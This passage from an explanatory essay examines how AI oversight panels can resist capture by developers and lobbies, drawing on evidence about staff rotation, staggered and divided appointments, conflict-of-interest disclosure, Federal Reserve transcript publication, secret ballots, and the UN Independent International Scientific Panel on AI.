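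Evidence from real administrations is much harder to get. As Abbink pointed out, nobody can measure corruption reliably before and after a reform, and governments tend to act after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway. Customs services may be the best place to look, because some regularly move officials between offices to prevent corruption. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* reviews this practice.

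The experiment probably overstates how much rotation would protect an AI panel. Abbink's players could not identify their partners, so no firm could build a reputation. Everyone on an AI panel knows the leading developers, so rotation would weaken personal ties but not the kind of corporate reputation that Dal Bó's lobby relied on.

### What turnover costs

Abbink's experiment did not measure the drawbacks of rotation, such as extra training and officials who know less about their current work. If a new member of a nine-person AI panel needs a year to learn the subject and the procedures, three of the nine are learning at any time under staggered three-year terms, compared with one under staggered nine-year terms.

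Inexperienced members also depend more on the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare the papers and often draft the text. A lobby may then gain more influence by approaching the staff than the members, as it may by approaching the organisers of a citizens' assembly.

Short terms also put more people on the job market. Three members a year leave the panel with three-year terms and look for their next position, compared with one a year under nine-year terms. Letting members serve again would reduce this turnover but give them a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. A single long term does more to avoid both problems, especially for people near the end of their careers, although a bad appointment also lasts the full term.

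### Who fills the empty seats?

Every vacancy sets back a lobby that has cultivated the departing member, but it also lets the appointer choose a replacement. If a panel of nine replaces three members a year, the appointer has chosen six of the nine, a majority, after the second round. With one vacancy a year, choosing a majority takes five years. A minister or chief executive who makes the appointments can therefore take over a fast-rotating panel without breaking a rule or dismissing anyone.

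Dividing the appointments prevents this. Suppose three institutions each fill one of the three vacancies every year. None of them ever has more than three appointees on the nine-seat panel, so at least two would have to cooperate to control a majority. But the institutions have to be independent, because if all three depend on the same developer for money, that developer may in effect control all nine seats.

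The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, combines slow rotation with divided appointment. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) describes its structure. The US president appoints seven governors, with the Senate's consent, to staggered 14-year terms. The boards of twelve regional banks choose their own presidents, subject to the governors' approval. Twelve people vote at each meeting: the governors, the president of the New York bank, and four of the other eleven bank presidents, who rotate yearly.

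If Federal Reserve governors left only when their staggered terms ended, one seat would fall vacant every two years. A US president would need eight years to appoint four governors and 14 to appoint all seven, who hold a bare majority of the twelve votes on the Federal Open Market Committee. Early resignations can speed this up considerably.

The bank presidents who have no vote in a given year still attend meetings and give their opinions. An AI panel could likewise keep its members and rotate only their votes, which would preserve more expertise than replacing them. But the members would also keep their relationships with lobbyists, so this would be a weaker defence against capture.

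No schedule of terms protects members from dismissal, as Kennedy's removal of the whole vaccine committee showed.

### Five things a panel can publish

"Transparency" covers several practices with different effects.

| What the panel publishes | What outsiders can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | Who could gain from a decision | Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate |
| Evidence | Whether the panel saw a fair selection | Trade secrets or dangerous details may leak |
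| Deliberations | How members reached the decision | Members may hide doubts and disagreements |
| Individual votes | Whether votes follow members' ties | A lobby can check the votes too |
| Reasons | Whether the argument is sound | The stated reasons may not be the real ones |

The strongest case is for publishing evidence. This makes information capture harder, because an outside researcher can point out a missing study, and it does not reveal votes to a lobby. A panel could withhold dangerous details, such as how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and still list every test it considered.

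### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing financial interests can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their experiment, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

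Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel entitled to push their own interests once they have given a warning. Suppose an AI model fails 10% of its safety tests. A consultant with an undisclosed tie to the developer tells a panel that the figure is 8%, and the panel believes him. If he has to disclose the tie, he might say 5%. The panel, now suspicious, raises that to 6%, which is further from the true figure than 8%.

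The same researchers examined both reasons in further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Other laboratory studies have been more favourable to disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts are still dangerous in medicine.

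These experiments mostly concern an adviser and the person who has to use the advice. A panel's disclosures also reach journalists, rival experts and the convenor, who can compare members and exclude some. The FDA research on members' ties and votes depended on records of those ties. Disclosure is therefore more useful as a basis for other rules, such as recusal, than as a warning that leaves listeners to correct the advice themselves.

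### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

Until October 1993, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings. That month they learned that transcripts existed. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Researchers could then compare what members said before and after they learned that the public would read it.

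*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that FOMC members became less likely to disagree with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. The formal votes would not have shown much of this. *The FOMC*, an analysis of the transcripts, found that members officially dissented 7.5% of the time but disagreed about short-term interest rates in discussion around 30% of the time.

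Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, objected that the drop was small and that new, more moderate members had joined. They counted the sentences in every meeting from 1978 to 2007 that contained terms associated with reasoning. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. Once they allowed for this and other factors, publication had no significant effect. Their count suggests that members went on giving reasons, but it can't show whether members kept unpopular opinions to themselves.

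Openness may also have made members work harder. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied less experienced members, who had the most reputation still to build. In the part of the meeting that members prepare for, they cited more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the freer policy discussion, they interjected less and used less dissenting language. But they gained influence over what others talked about, which Hansen and colleagues took as a sign that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

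Iaryczower and colleagues estimated whether the decisions improved. Using 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008, they found that governors' disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points and bank presidents' by about four. Yet in their model, members were more likely overall to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, because they suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased. Expecting publication improved recommendations in recessions but worsened them in booms. These results depend on the model's account of which policy was right, which nobody can observe directly.

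The bank presidents also paid more attention to unemployment in their own regions once they knew the public would read their remarks. An AI panel member nominated by a trade association or a charity might likewise start to speak with the published record in mind. The effect of publication depends largely on whose opinion members care about. An AI expert whose next job is likely to be with a developer might be more careful not to offend developers if transcripts are published.

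### An experiment on secret and open votes

The Fed's history doesn't show the separate effects of publishing votes and publishing discussions. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, separated them in a laboratory experiment with 132 students in Zurich. Committees of two had to decide whether a hidden jar was blue or red. Each member had a 25% chance of knowing the colour for certain, and otherwise received a hint that was right 55% of the time. Before voting, the members could tell each other what they knew. The committee chose blue, the status quo, unless both voted for red.

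A third student then estimated how likely each member was to have been well informed, and members earned more when this estimate was higher. Members therefore cared about looking competent and had no direct stake in the decision. The table shows how often committees were wrong.

| What the third student saw | Jar was blue | Jar was red | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
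| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, but openness clearly changed which mistakes committees made. A member who switched sides after hearing a better-informed colleague would have revealed their ignorance, so some members stuck to their own weak hint. Because red needed both votes, their committees stayed with blue. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that publishing only the votes would do no harm as long as members could talk in private, but it had almost the same effect as publishing everything.

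If an AI panel needs unanimity to adopt a new testing rule, open votes might block some necessary rules as well as some unnecessary ones. A developer that preferred no rule would benefit without influencing anyone. The effect should be weaker under simple majority voting, where one stubborn member can't block a proposal.

### A lobby can read the votes too

Open votes let the public see whether a member with ties to a developer keeps voting for what the developer wants. They also let the developer check that it got the votes it paid for, which is why a secret ballot made Dal Bó's committee more expensive to capture. An appointer can likewise check how members voted before deciding whom to reappoint.

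A secret ballot protects members only if they can't prove how they voted. If the panel announces that all nine members voted yes, everyone knows how each member voted, so it should announce only whether the proposal passed. It should also stop members from photographing their ballots. Even then, a lobby can pay members based on the result or control the evidence.

Whether votes should be secret depends on which threat is most likely. Secrecy helps against bribes and pressure, which work by changing how members vote. It doesn't help when an appointer picks people who already agree with him, because they will vote his way without being watched. Open votes would at least make that pattern visible.

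Some designs try to keep some of the benefits of both secrecy and transparency. A panel can vote in secret but publish its reasons, including dissenting arguments, without naming members. Outsiders can then challenge a false claim without knowing who made it. But readers may recognise a dissenter on a small panel by the argument, and a member can still defend a rule in the discussion and vote against it in secret.

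Another compromise is to delay publication. The Fed waits five years, and the Bank of England chose eight. A delay shields members from immediate pressure, but like a cooling-off period, it removes only part of the value of a later reward. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a reward that arrives after five years keeps about 62% of its value. Publishing votes late would also give researchers data to look for capture, although a rule about chatbots might be obsolete by the time they found evidence of it.

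A large panel could instead have an auditor publish how members with and without company ties voted, as two groups, over several years. This would reveal a pattern of bias without identifying anyone's vote. If only one member had company ties, it would reveal that member's entire voting record.

### The rules of the UN's panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, uses some of these safeguards. It assesses research and does not set rules, but governments may base their rules on its reports. Its charter is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

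The charter sets a three-year term and does not mention whether members can serve again. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, all 40 terms run from February 2026 to February 2029. Because the terms aren't staggered, one round of appointments could replace every member and leave the panel with no experience. The Secretary-General recommends the full list and the General Assembly appoints it, so both have to agree, but neither has seats it can fill on its own.

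No more than two members of the UN's AI panel may share a nationality or an affiliation, which limits any one company to 5% of the seats but does not limit the industry as a whole. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, also writes that the members meet mostly online and that few know UN procedure. This makes the secretariat important. He reports that governments did not want to entrust it to the UN's digital technology office, but the UN says that this office coordinates it. The UN also says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval.

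Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but the charter does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found no declarations of individual members' interests in the panel's first report. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps such forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

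The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It notes that "no member endorses every point" but does not list the points members disputed. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish members' interests, records of its deliberations and competing views. They stress that the gaps are not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

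Unlike JTC 21, the UN at least names its panel's members. Nobody appears to have tested whether rotation, divided appointment, disclosure or secret ballots reduce capture in any AI body. Researchers cannot study the effect of rotation on the UN panel until its first members leave in 2029.
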